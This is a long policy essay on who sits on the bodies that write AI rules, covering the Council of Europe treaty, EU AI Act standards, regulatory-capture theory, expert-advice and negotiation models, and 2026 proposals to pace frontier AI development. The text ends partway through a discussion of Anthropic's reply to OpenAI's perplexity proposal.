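# Who Takes Part in Writing AI Rules, and How It Changes the Rules

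## How AI rules are written and what a seat allows

Between 2022 and 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, negotiated a treaty on artificial intelligence. Its terms of reference for the negotiating committee, *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), allowed both the campaign group Human Rights Watch and the United States, which is not a member state, to send representatives "without the right to vote". Both could comment on the draft treaty, but the United States could also refuse to sign it, which mattered a good deal to governments that wanted the home country of most leading AI companies to join.

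AI rules include legislation, treaties between governments, technical standards, voluntary codes for companies, and agreements under which companies let governments test their models. A seat is a recognised right to take part in making one of these texts, from sending in comments to holding a veto. Critics of how these texts are written often argue that companies have too many seats or rights groups too few. They assume that different participants would have written a different rule. That may well be true, but it needs evidence, and the evidence is hard to interpret without knowing what a given seat lets its holder do.

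### Where the rules are written

A treaty begins with an organisation of states. At the Council of Europe, the Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, set up a Committee on Artificial Intelligence to negotiate the treaty. Each member state had one vote in that committee. A drafting group open only to potential parties (the governments that could later join, and the EU) worked on the text, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it in May 2024. A government takes on legal duties only when it ratifies the treaty, which needs five ratifications, three of them from member states, to enter into force (Hoxtell, 2025, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The United States signed in September 2024 but has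 not ratified.

Private bodies write technical standards, though in the EU a public authority starts the process. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems by their level of risk, sets general requirements and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. The Commission sent its AI request to CEN and CENELEC, two organisations made up of national standards bodies, and their joint committee JTC 21 does the work. Experts appointed by the national bodies write the drafts, outsiders can comment during a public enquiry, and the national bodies vote on the result. In a reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission described its officials in JTC 21 as observers and counsellors who explain the law to the experts but neither vote nor draft. The Commission exercises its power afterwards, when it assesses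 the finished standard and decides whether to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It has already judged one international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for the Act's quality-management requirement, partly because "risk" has a different meaning in the standard than in the Act.

That reference in the Official Journal gives a standard its legal effect, called a presumption of conformity. If a company follows the standard, the authorities must assume that it meets the matching requirements of the law unless someone shows otherwise. The text of the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, limits this presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to make its own case that it complies, which a regulator may not accept. Most companies prefer to follow the standard, so a voluntary document from a private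 committee can end up determining what the law requires of them day to day.

No standard for the AI Act had appeared in the Official Journal when the Commission wrote its reply, some time after September 2025, and the Commission said the delay worried it. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. One reason was to give companies the standards before the duties apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. So the speed of a drafting committee, as well as the wording it chooses, can affect a law.

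The EU chose a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots, because the Act's duties for them were to apply within twelve months and standards take much longer. The AI Office, part of the Commission, convened the process and appointed independent experts to chair the working groups that produced the drafts. About 1,000 people attended the opening plenary in September 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis of the first draft by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Participants could comment on successive drafts but could not vote on them. The AI Office and a board of national authorities judge whether the code is adequate, and the Commission may then give it general validity across the EU. Signing is voluntary, and its effect for a company resembles a presumption of conformity, although that term applies only to harmonised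 standards.

Testing agreements involve the fewest people. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and develops methods for testing them. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute and a company negotiate directly over which models the institute may examine, how early, with what access and what it may publish. Both sides draft the agreement and must accept it, and they usually don't release the full text. In August 2024 the American institute announced such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, covering major models before and after release. Where no law requires the testing, an agreement lasts as long as both sides want it to. Rights groups, rival companies and other governments have no seat in the negotiations.

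### What each kind of seat allows

The formal rights vary from one setting to another, but they fall into a rough order, from the least to the most:

1. Submitting comments. This is open to the most people and commits the drafters to very little. The timing matters a lot. The AI Office received more than 400 written contributions before the first draft of the code existed, whereas the public enquiry on a standard comes when the experts have already settled most of the text.

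2. Observing, which means attending and speaking without a vote. Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), a committee normally admits an observer only by unanimous decision of its members. Observers also pay their own way, while the organisation covers the travel of one delegate from each member state. The AI committee planned four meetings of three days each for 2023, so even this seat favours groups with money and staff.

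3. Seeing drafts. The same resolution entitles observers to committee documents on an equal basis with members. That right can be worth less than it sounds. Hoxtell reports that the treaty's drafting group classified its papers, so observers could not easily consult the organisations they represented, and the timetable left them little time to comment anyway.

4. Drafting. Whoever writes the text chooses the wording that everyone else then has to argue against. In January 2023 several observers asked to sit in on the treaty's drafting group, if only passively, and the committee refused. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), it offered them the group's drafts within a few days of each session, with reasons for the changes, and the chance to propose text in reply.

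5. Voting. A vote also carries control over what others can put forward. At the Council of Europe, an observer's proposal goes to a vote only if a member sponsors it, and only a member can ask to reopen a decision, which then takes two-thirds of the votes cast.

6. Vetoing. Under a consensus rule a text passes only if no voting member objects, so each of them can block it. Real rules are often softer than this. A Council of Europe committee of the AI committee's type aims at unanimous recommendations on matters of substance but can fall back on a majority one that notes the dissent. Standards bodies speak of consensus too, and mean by it the absence of sustained opposition to important points.

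Another kind of refusal does not appear in any rules of procedure. A state can decline to ratify a treaty, and a company can decline to sign a code or hand over a model. Formally, this blocks only the refuser's own participation, but it works like a veto when the others think the rule is hardly worth having without that state or company.

The order therefore doesn't reliably show who has power. The European Commission ranks near the bottom in JTC 21, where it can't vote or take part in drafting, but no standard gains legal effect until the Commission approves it. The United States had no vote in Strasbourg, but it had a place in the drafting group as a potential party, and Hoxtell concludes that the United States and the Commission dominated the negotiations.

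### What makes a rule strong

Claims that someone weakened a rule need some account of strength. Four properties cover most of what people mean:

- Scope is what and whom the rule covers, for instance whether it reaches private companies or only public authorities.
- Bindingness is whether those it covers have a legal duty to follow it.
- Specificity is how precisely it says what they must do.
- Enforcement is what happens if they don't, and who checks.

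A rule's legal force, scope and specificity can vary independently. The Council of Europe treaty binds the states that ratify it, but it works through general principles, exempts national security and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. A technical standard is voluntary but may specify a test procedure step by step. Calling either one simply the stronger rule would be misleading, and a group that fails to get the scope it wanted may still get more specific requirements in the same negotiation.

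The number of adopters is a separate measure from a rule's strength. Hoxtell describes the main tension in the treaty talks as one between depth (how precise and prescriptive the provisions would be) and breadth (how many states would find them acceptable). Many European governments preferred a less ambitious text that more states would join. Suppose negotiators drop an obligation and ten more states sign as a result. If adopters counted towards strength, the same deletion would make the rule both weaker and stronger, and readers could not see that negotiators had traded depth for breadth or judge whether the trade was a good one.

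The treaty has 21 adopters if signatures are counted, but only one if ratifications are. Adopters also don't all take on the same duties. Norway declared on signing that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures" for companies not acting for public authorities.

It also matters when a text became weak, and the final wording doesn't show this. A rule may be vague because a participant had the detail removed, or because nobody with a vote ever wanted it.

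### Why influence is hard to prove

Companies wanted the Council of Europe treaty to define AI narrowly, stay consistent with existing frameworks and add no new top-down rules, and they mostly got what they wanted. This doesn't prove that their seats in the negotiations shaped the text. Hoxtell's interviews indicate that company representatives saw early on that governments already leaned towards their position, so they said rather little. Their attendance fell considerably after the committee released a consolidated draft in July 2023. Companies may still have influenced the treaty at an earlier stage, for example by lobbying in national capitals.

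Attendance is also a poor guide to influence because the groups with the most at stake in a rule tend to send the most people. The European Commission defends industry's large role in AI standards by saying that companies are the standards' main users and have the technical expertise. If a standard suits industry, industry's experts may have shaped it in their favor, or the task may have called for a document that industry could use, which would also explain why the experts came. A simple correlation between company seats and company-friendly rules is consistent with both explanations.

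Both difficulties arise because we can observe only one version of the rule. The effect of a seat is the difference between the rule written with the seat filled and the rule that would have been written with it empty, all else equal. Drafters may also leave out a provision because they expect an important state or company to reject it, which makes the effect even harder to detect, since there is then no deletion to find.

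Researchers have to study the missing rule indirectly. One method is to compare successive drafts, noting where the text became narrower, vaguer or easier to get around, and who was taking part at the time. This provides dates and exact wording, which are much better evidence than general impressions. It cannot by itself show who caused a change, and it misses whatever happened before the first draft.

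Another method is to compare each group's requests, which are often on record, with the final text. For example, in the *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), organisations that described themselves as "not part of the drafting group" asked the committee to use an earlier expert outline of the treaty as a baseline and strengthen its human rights protection. But a group may get most of what it asked for because it was lucky or asked for little, as the companies' experience in Strasbourg suggests, and a group that got little may have stopped something worse.

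Interviews and first-hand accounts can reveal motives and private exchanges that no draft records, but they come from people with reasons to tell the story a certain way. Officials assured Hoxtell that civil society groups had changed governments' positions and some of the treaty's language. He cites a single interview for this, and officials who had kept those groups out of the drafting would want to think so. Official records are not neutral either. The Council of Europe's meeting report treats the closed drafting group as a decision the committee had made in September 2022. In *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation with observer status, wrote instead that the United States had proposed the group with support from Canada and the United Kingdom, and that the minutes then presented it as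 approved without formal approval by consensus. The ICC had its own stake because it was among those shut out, but its account names the government that made the proposal, which the official report does not.

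## The view that industry seats weaken the rules

Critics of industry's role in AI rule-making usually describe the problem as regulatory capture, meaning that an industry steers regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. They argue that companies fill the committees because a company can gain far more from a change in the text than any one member of the public can lose, and that the text ends up weaker than the public would want. The argument is much older than AI. It convincingly explains who takes part, but there is less evidence that their participation changes the rules.

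### Why firms organise and the public doesn't

The economist George Stigler gave the classic version of this view in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He described industries as getting regulation from political parties in exchange for votes and money, and wrote that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

Suppose a change to a draft rule saves each of ten firms 10 million dollars a year and costs each of 100 million people 2 dollars. The firms gain 100 million dollars and the public loses 200 million, so the change does more harm than good. Now suppose that a lobbying campaign costs 3 million dollars and raises the chance of the change from zero to one half. A single firm expects to gain 5 million dollars from the campaign, so it would be willing to pay for all of it. A member of the public expects to lose one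 dollar, which is worth less than the time it takes to find out that the draft exists. Three cents from each person would fund an equal opposing campaign, but people who didn't contribute would benefit as much as those who did, and each contribution would cost more to collect than it brought in.

The same arithmetic applies to committee seats. If keeping an expert on a committee costs 300,000 dollars a year, that is 3 percent of what one firm stands to gain. To pay for the same expert, a consumer group would need 150,000 people to each give the full two dollars they have at stake.

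Stigler's main real-world example was the American limit on oil imports, which he estimated cost at least 5 billion dollars a year in higher prices. He thought a direct and informed vote would have rejected it. But voters rarely get such a vote. They choose representatives who decide hundreds of questions, and a representative can't stay in office on the support of people who each mildly dislike one subsidy. In Stigler's account, the political system responds to strong preferences, including those of small groups, and filters out weak ones.

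The theory also implies that companies should do worse when the people they would harm are few and organised. Stigler expected an occupation to have trouble getting a protective licence if it worked for a single industry with few employers, because those employers would fight the licence. By the same reasoning, an AI rule that costs film studios a lot of money should meet strong opposition, while one that slightly raises everybody's chance of an unfair credit decision may meet none. The theory should work best for technical wording in a standard or an annex, since hardly anyone outside the room will know what changed.

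Stigler's statistical evidence was weak. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found them looser where farms had more trucks, and where rail journeys were longer and trucks therefore competed less with trains. He took this to mean that farmers and railroads were getting the limits they wanted. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay another explanation: thinly populated states have longer rail journeys and also less danger from heavy trucks, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set the same limits. Some individual cases are harder to explain this way. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

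Later events also counted against the sweeping version of the theory. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, which Stigler had used as examples of industries protected by regulation. Around the same time, it adopted environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed. Stigler himself had conceded that large industries don't always get what they want. According to an essay in ProMarket (2021), economists soon replaced the idea of total capture with one of competition among interests. A more modest claim has lasted, which is that regulators will always hear from industry, while any other group has to organise before it can have influence. That claim can explain why companies hold so many seats, but it doesn't show that the seats weaken the rules.

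### What would count as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture far too easily, often from nothing more than a motive and a regulation that happens to suit an industry. They ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, in a form that someone else could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
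3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This standard is hard to meet. For example, historians of regulation have often cited an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new railroad regulator, because such a body would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only that an interested observer expected capture. They think the best-documented American case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's count had not admitted any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even there, they find the third point hard to prove.

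The Council of Europe treaty suited companies, but their representatives said so little in the negotiations that, on the evidence so far, it would also fail the third test.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture, a difference that affects what to do about it. In the earlier example, a change to the draft costs the public 200 million dollars. If the rule would otherwise have been worth 500 million to the public, it is still worth 300 million, and the capture is weak because the public is still better off than with no rule. If the rule would have been worth only 150 million, the same change leaves the public 50 million worse off than with no rule, and the capture is strong. In the conclusion to their book, Carpenter and Moss write that most regulation, perhaps all of it, is weakly captured, and that they suspect strong capture is far less common.

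"Strong" here describes the capture, not the rule, so a strongly captured rule could be very strict if the strictness keeps competitors out. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where companies make rules or enforcement laxer than the public interest requires. Critics of industry seats on AI committees generally have this kind of capture in mind.

### Influence without bribery

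Two mechanisms that don't require anyone to pay or threaten an official seem especially likely in AI, where companies know much more about the technology than their regulators do.

Information capture means an industry shapes what policymakers know. Suppose a committee has to decide how thoroughly developers should test a model before release, and only the developers have run such tests. Their experts can describe the tests that went smoothly, stress the cost of the others and leave out results that would support a stricter rule. Everything they tell the committee may be true. The other members then draw a reasonable conclusion from selected facts, without anyone having to pressure them. Giving officials more material than they can read may work as well as withholding information.

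Regulators would be less exposed to this kind of capture if they employed enough experts of their own. But they struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more, according to a policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The brief warns that letting companies alone decide what regulators need to know creates the conditions for capture.

Cultural capture, a term from the legal scholar James Kwak, means that officials come to share an industry's assumptions. They may belong to the same social circles as its staff, identify with them, or defer to them because they seem clever and successful. After enough meetings, an official may find it hard to see the problem any other way, and may not notice the change.

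Cultural capture fits awkwardly with the third test. Carpenter and Moss count it only if firms deliberately set out to shape the intellectual climate for their own benefit, and they accept that requiring intent may exclude some real cases. The requirement seems sensible for accusing someone, but intent matters less for deciding whether company seats change the text, because a committee that has absorbed an industry's assumptions will write a different rule whether or not anyone planned it. Such a change would be very hard to detect, because minutes record objections and amendments, and a committee that already agrees with the industry has no reason to make either.

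### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, made an early attempt to find out which of these mechanisms are at work in AI. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, mostly in the United States and drawn from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They approached nobody who was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms and asked which ones mattered most at the time. These came up most often:

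| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials directly, in meetings and at events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select information about their systems | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from deference to their expertise and prestige | 7 |
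| Media capture | Influence coverage through sponsorship and relationships | 7 |

Interviewees explained how industry participation could weaken a rule. One person who had worked in Congress said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A British policy expert added that this turns a political question in which many groups have a stake into a technical one that few can help decide. Others described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the computing-power threshold above which a model counts as advanced.

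Wei and colleagues also cite data that fit Stigler's prediction about who organises. Industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023 and accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission figures held that year.

But most of the interviewees were worried that American policy on general-purpose AI might be captured in the future, and did not think it already had been. They also didn't agree on what the public interest was. Between them they named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. Without an agreed goal, it is hard to meet the first of Carpenter and Moss's tests.

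The table counts the interviews in which someone named a channel as important, not how often companies used it or how well it worked. Showing people a list of mechanisms probably also led them to mention more. The sample was small and not random, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

Companies don't need a seat to set the agenda, which is the channel at the top of the table. They can do it by hosting workshops, warning about competition with China, or publishing a safety policy that legislators later treat as a template. One interviewee thought that the period before anyone has drafted a proposal might matter most, because it fixes the framing. If so, a committee that excluded companies could still end up working from an industry agenda. Advocacy, too, mostly takes place in private meetings and over dinner. Only one interviewee raised the possibility that companies were obstructing AI standards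 bodies from the inside.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, took a broader approach and reached a more alarming conclusion. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who own shares in companies they regulate), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They chose 25 at random from their own collection. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of the EU's final negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits, sampled from a much larger set of search results.

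Two members of the team read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw and the supporting passages. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on, which left 249 instances. The most frequent categories were influence over debate and evasion of the law. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

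Settling disagreements by discussion is a normal way to code text, but the two readers' codes initially had no overlap on a third of the articles, so a different pair might well have arrived at a different total. The choice of articles also made a big difference. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. This is probably because the researchers had collected articles *about* lobbying, while a typical wire report on a summit doesn't mention it. Companies are unlikely to have lobbied less in the events Reuters covered. Either way, the frequencies are better evidence of what journalists report than of what companies do.

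The list also counts lobbying, exaggerating what AI can do and breaking copyright law as capture, whether or not any rule changed as a result. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, these are at most attempts at capture, and some of them concern compliance with existing law rather than how new law is written. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't establish cause and effect and are meant to suggest hypotheses.

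Both studies give good reason to think that the channels of influence exist and that companies use them. But neither study compared two versions of a rule, so they cannot show how much any rule changed or whether an industry seat caused the change.

This makes it hard to judge the remedies that Birhane and colleagues recommend. Borrowing from campaigns against the tobacco industry, they call for a separation between public and private interests, with binding rules on contact between governments and industry. They still write that democratic regulators ought to attend to an industry's concerns. A modest version would ban officials from owning shares in the companies they regulate and make them disclose meetings, which seems worthwhile even if capture is rare. A stronger version would exclude companies from the drafting. The case for that depends on how much their presence weakens the text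 and what the drafters would lose without them.

### The opposite story: large firms that want strict rules

Stigler's theory of capture starts from the same incentives but predicts stricter rules. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep new competitors out, and he thought most would prefer this to a cash subsidy, which they would have to share with newcomers.

Suppose an AI rule costs each developer 20 million dollars a year, whatever its size. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in 10 billion dollars a year, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in 40 million, and the start-up will probably close or sell itself. If the large company expects to earn an extra 50 million a year without the start-up, it has a financial reason to support the rule, though its stated concern about safety may still be sincere.

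The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies a well-known version of this idea to AI. In the story of the "bootleggers and Baptists", Baptists support a ban on selling alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition. R Street compares advocates of AI safety to the Baptists.

If this is right, company seats might make rules stricter on paper, so a demanding standard from a committee full of industry experts would not be evidence against capture. A company that wants a barrier to entry would probably favour fixed costs that also fall on small developers and resist exemptions, while one that wants less regulation would probably favour exemptions and higher thresholds. The changes to the AI Act that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described fit the second pattern, although smaller companies may have pushed for them.

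The interviews also lean that way, as most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed the use of AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had no position to protect because they had not yet commercialised their products, but they have since done so. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter in a business where training a model can cost a billion dollars. This argument applies better to companies that build the most advanced models than to the many smaller ones that adapt existing models. The former congressional staffer, however, suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

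Carpenter and Moss give a more general reason to expect weakening. Lower costs could benefit all companies in an industry, so they can easily agree to ask for less regulation, whereas a barrier to entry helps some of them and hurts others. A company's public support for regulation isn't a reliable sign of whether it wants weaker rules or a barrier to entry, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies that back AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Companies may still have sought a particular rule as a barrier to entry, but I would not assume so without evidence of who asked for what.

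The risk of capture can also be used as an argument against regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives it as one reason not to have a central government AI regulator at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's superior information make AI especially prone to capture. Both arguments deserve an answer on their merits, but companies that would prefer no regulation can make them too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of corporate accusations of capture that serve the accuser's interests.

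Carpenter and Moss argue that Stigler and many of his followers moved too quickly from claiming that an industry had captured a regulation to concluding that the government should drop it. That conclusion follows only if the capture is strong, meaning that the public would be better off with no rule, and showing this takes much more than showing that companies took part in writing the rule. Even strong capture doesn't always justify repeal. Where companies have made a rule too lax to be worth keeping, Carpenter and Moss suggest that the answer may be to replace it with one that constrains them.

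## The view that rules need industry knowledge and private negotiation

People who defend giving companies seats on the committees that write AI rules usually accept that companies have their own interests. They argue that rules written without companies would be worse, because companies know things that officials don't. Some add that any negotiation goes better when nobody can quote the negotiators in public. The first argument supports letting companies comment, attend and perhaps draft, but the second supports keeping nearly everyone out of the committee, which may include companies.

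### What companies know

An official who writes a testing requirement needs to know which tests exist, how often they give the wrong answer and what they cost. Developers have run most of these tests. If the official guesses and requires a test that nobody can perform, companies will run something similar and the regulator will have to accept it. A rule that requires less than developers already do won't change their behavior.

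Companies also have to apply the rule, so their engineers will notice if two clauses conflict or if a definition covers a product nobody had in mind. These problems are much easier to fix before the rule is adopted than afterwards. The European Commission defends industry's role in AI standards on both points.

The argument is stronger for a technology that changes quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a stake in how much lawmakers rely on developers, but the problem he describes is real. The AI Act, for example, sets a fixed computing-power threshold for advanced models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a personal comment by an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models independently, that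 much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of computing power. If that is right, the threshold will miss more capable models every year, and officials who don't follow the research may not notice.

### How much a biased expert can convey

The regulator has to get this knowledge from people with a stake in its decision. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much of the knowledge such an expert can convey. They assumed that the expert can say anything without penalty, that the regulator can't check it, and that both know how far apart their preferences are.

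Suppose the right degree of leniency for a rule lies somewhere between 0 (very strict) and 1 (very lenient). The expert knows the right value, while the regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants to choose exactly the right value, and the expert wants the choice to be 0.1 higher. For each of them, the loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the chosen value and the one they want, so a miss twice as large is four times as bad.

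The expert can't credibly report the exact number. If the regulator believed the reports, an expert who knew that the right value was 0.5 would report 0.6. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.1, an expert who expected the subtraction would add 0.2, and so on, until the regulator could learn nothing from an exact report.

Vaguer advice can still be believable. Suppose the expert says only "be strict" or "be lenient", and says "be strict" whenever the right value is below some cut-off *c*. A regulator who hears "be strict" knows the value lies between 0 and *c*, and does best to choose the midpoint, *c*/2. The best choice after "be lenient" is the midpoint between *c* and 1, (1 + *c*)/2.

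The advice is credible only if the expert never gains by giving the other message. An expert who knows that the right value is exactly *c* must therefore find the two outcomes equally good. This expert wants *c* + 0.1, so that point has to lie halfway between the regulator's two choices:

*c* + 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = *c*/2 + 0.25

Subtracting *c*/2 and 0.1 from both sides leaves *c*/2 = 0.15, so *c* = 0.3. The regulator chooses 0.15 after "be strict" and 0.65 after "be lenient".

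An expert who knows that the right value is 0.25 would like 0.35. Advising strictness produces a rule of 0.15, which is 0.20 below what the expert wants, while advising leniency produces 0.65, which is 0.30 above it. The expert tells the truth because a lie would make the rule laxer than even the expert wants. More detailed advice would not stay truthful. Truthful advice requires each band of values to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three bands would need a total width of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the full range is only 1 wide.

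Without advice, the regulator chooses 0.5 and has a mean squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. With advice, the mean squared error within a band of width *w* is *w*²/12, and the right value falls in that band with probability *w*. The total across the two bands is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.031, so advice limited to two crude messages cuts the error by more than 60 percent.

The benefit shrinks quickly as the bias grows. For a bias of *b*, the cut-off is 0.5 − 2*b*. At a bias of 0.2, the expert advises strictness only when the right value is below 0.1, and the error is 0.061. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the cut-off is zero and the expert would recommend leniency whatever the right value is, so the regulator learns nothing from the advice.

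A regulator can learn from companies roughly how strict to be, as long as their interests aren't too far from the public's, but it shouldn't trust them on the exact threshold if nobody can check it. This weakens the argument that rules need industry knowledge, because companies most often say they are needed for exact thresholds and technical wording.

Advice is also more informative when it goes against the expert's interest. "Be strict" narrows the right value to a band 0.3 wide, while "be lenient" narrows it only to a band 0.7 wide. A company that says a rule should be tougher therefore deserves more attention than one that wants it relaxed, provided that its bias is towards leniency. If it wants a barrier against smaller competitors, it is biased towards strictness, and its call for a strict rule is then the less informative message.

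The same example can also be used to argue for self-regulation. If the regulator handed the decision to the expert, the rule would always be 0.1 too lenient. The squared error would be 0.01, less than a third of the error with advice. But this works only if the regulator is right that the bias is small. At a bias of 0.3, handing over the decision gives a squared error of 0.09, slightly worse than guessing. Nobody has a good way to measure a real company's bias, so it is safer to look for ways to check what companies say.

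### Why negotiators prefer closed doors

The second argument concerns bargaining. The political scientist David Stasavage analysed it in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004), using a model in which representatives negotiate for people who aren't sure that their representative shares their preferences. If those people can watch, the representative has a reason to prove loyalty by taking an uncompromising position, which Stasavage calls posturing, even when this makes the talks more likely to fail.

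A hypothetical example shows how negotiating in public can lead to a worse result. Two governments are negotiating over inspections of AI developers, and a compromise is worth 10 to each. A government that holds out gets 14 if the other gives way, but 40 percent of the time the talks collapse and it gets nothing. Holding out is therefore worth 8.4 on average, so a negotiator who cares only about the result will compromise. If the press is in the room, holding out also gives the negotiator a reputation for toughness, which is worth another 2 to them personally. Holding out is now worth 10.4 to the negotiator, so they hold out, and their country gets 1.6 less on average than it would from a compromise.

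Supporters of private negotiation argue that closed talks produce more agreements, and possibly stronger ones, because negotiators can make concessions without the press reporting that they backed down. This argument was part of the case for a states-only drafting group at the Council of Europe.

Stasavage also finds a serious drawback to private negotiation. The public sees the final text but not how the negotiators arrived at it. A representative whose own views are closer to an industry's than to the voters' can concede early and blame the other side. Voters can't tell whether their negotiator was weak or the opponent was difficult, so they don't know whom to replace. Open negotiation keeps representatives closer to what voters want but leads to more deadlock.

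Private bargaining is therefore least risky when people already have good reason to trust whoever represents them. In AI policy, they may not. If officials have absorbed an industry's assumptions, as the theory of cultural capture predicts, closed talks would also hide the evidence of this from the public.

Confidentiality can lead companies to disclose more, because a developer may tell a regulator about a failed safety test or an unreleased model but refuse to discuss it in front of competitors. But it also excludes the rivals, academics and campaigners who might have spotted an error or an omission. The regulator is then closer to the situation Crawford and Sobel assumed, in which nobody can check the expert's claims. Anyone who argues for both industry knowledge and private negotiation needs to address this problem.

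### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws by the start of December.

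Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It would also set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block the training or release of a model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Amodei had considered a cap on computing power for research but now prefers capability thresholds, under which a qualified agency would stop models whose safeguards hadn't kept up with their abilities. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

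OpenAI took a different approach. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that could inform safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives a quarter has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

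Companies would agree on a minimum loss for all models until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue more generally for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people, and for raising the limits as safeguards improve.

### What only the companies could supply

Pachocki's article contained figures that no outsider could have produced. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. A legislator setting a limit would need to know what models can do at each level, and very few organisations have models near these levels.

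Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, then argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the details.

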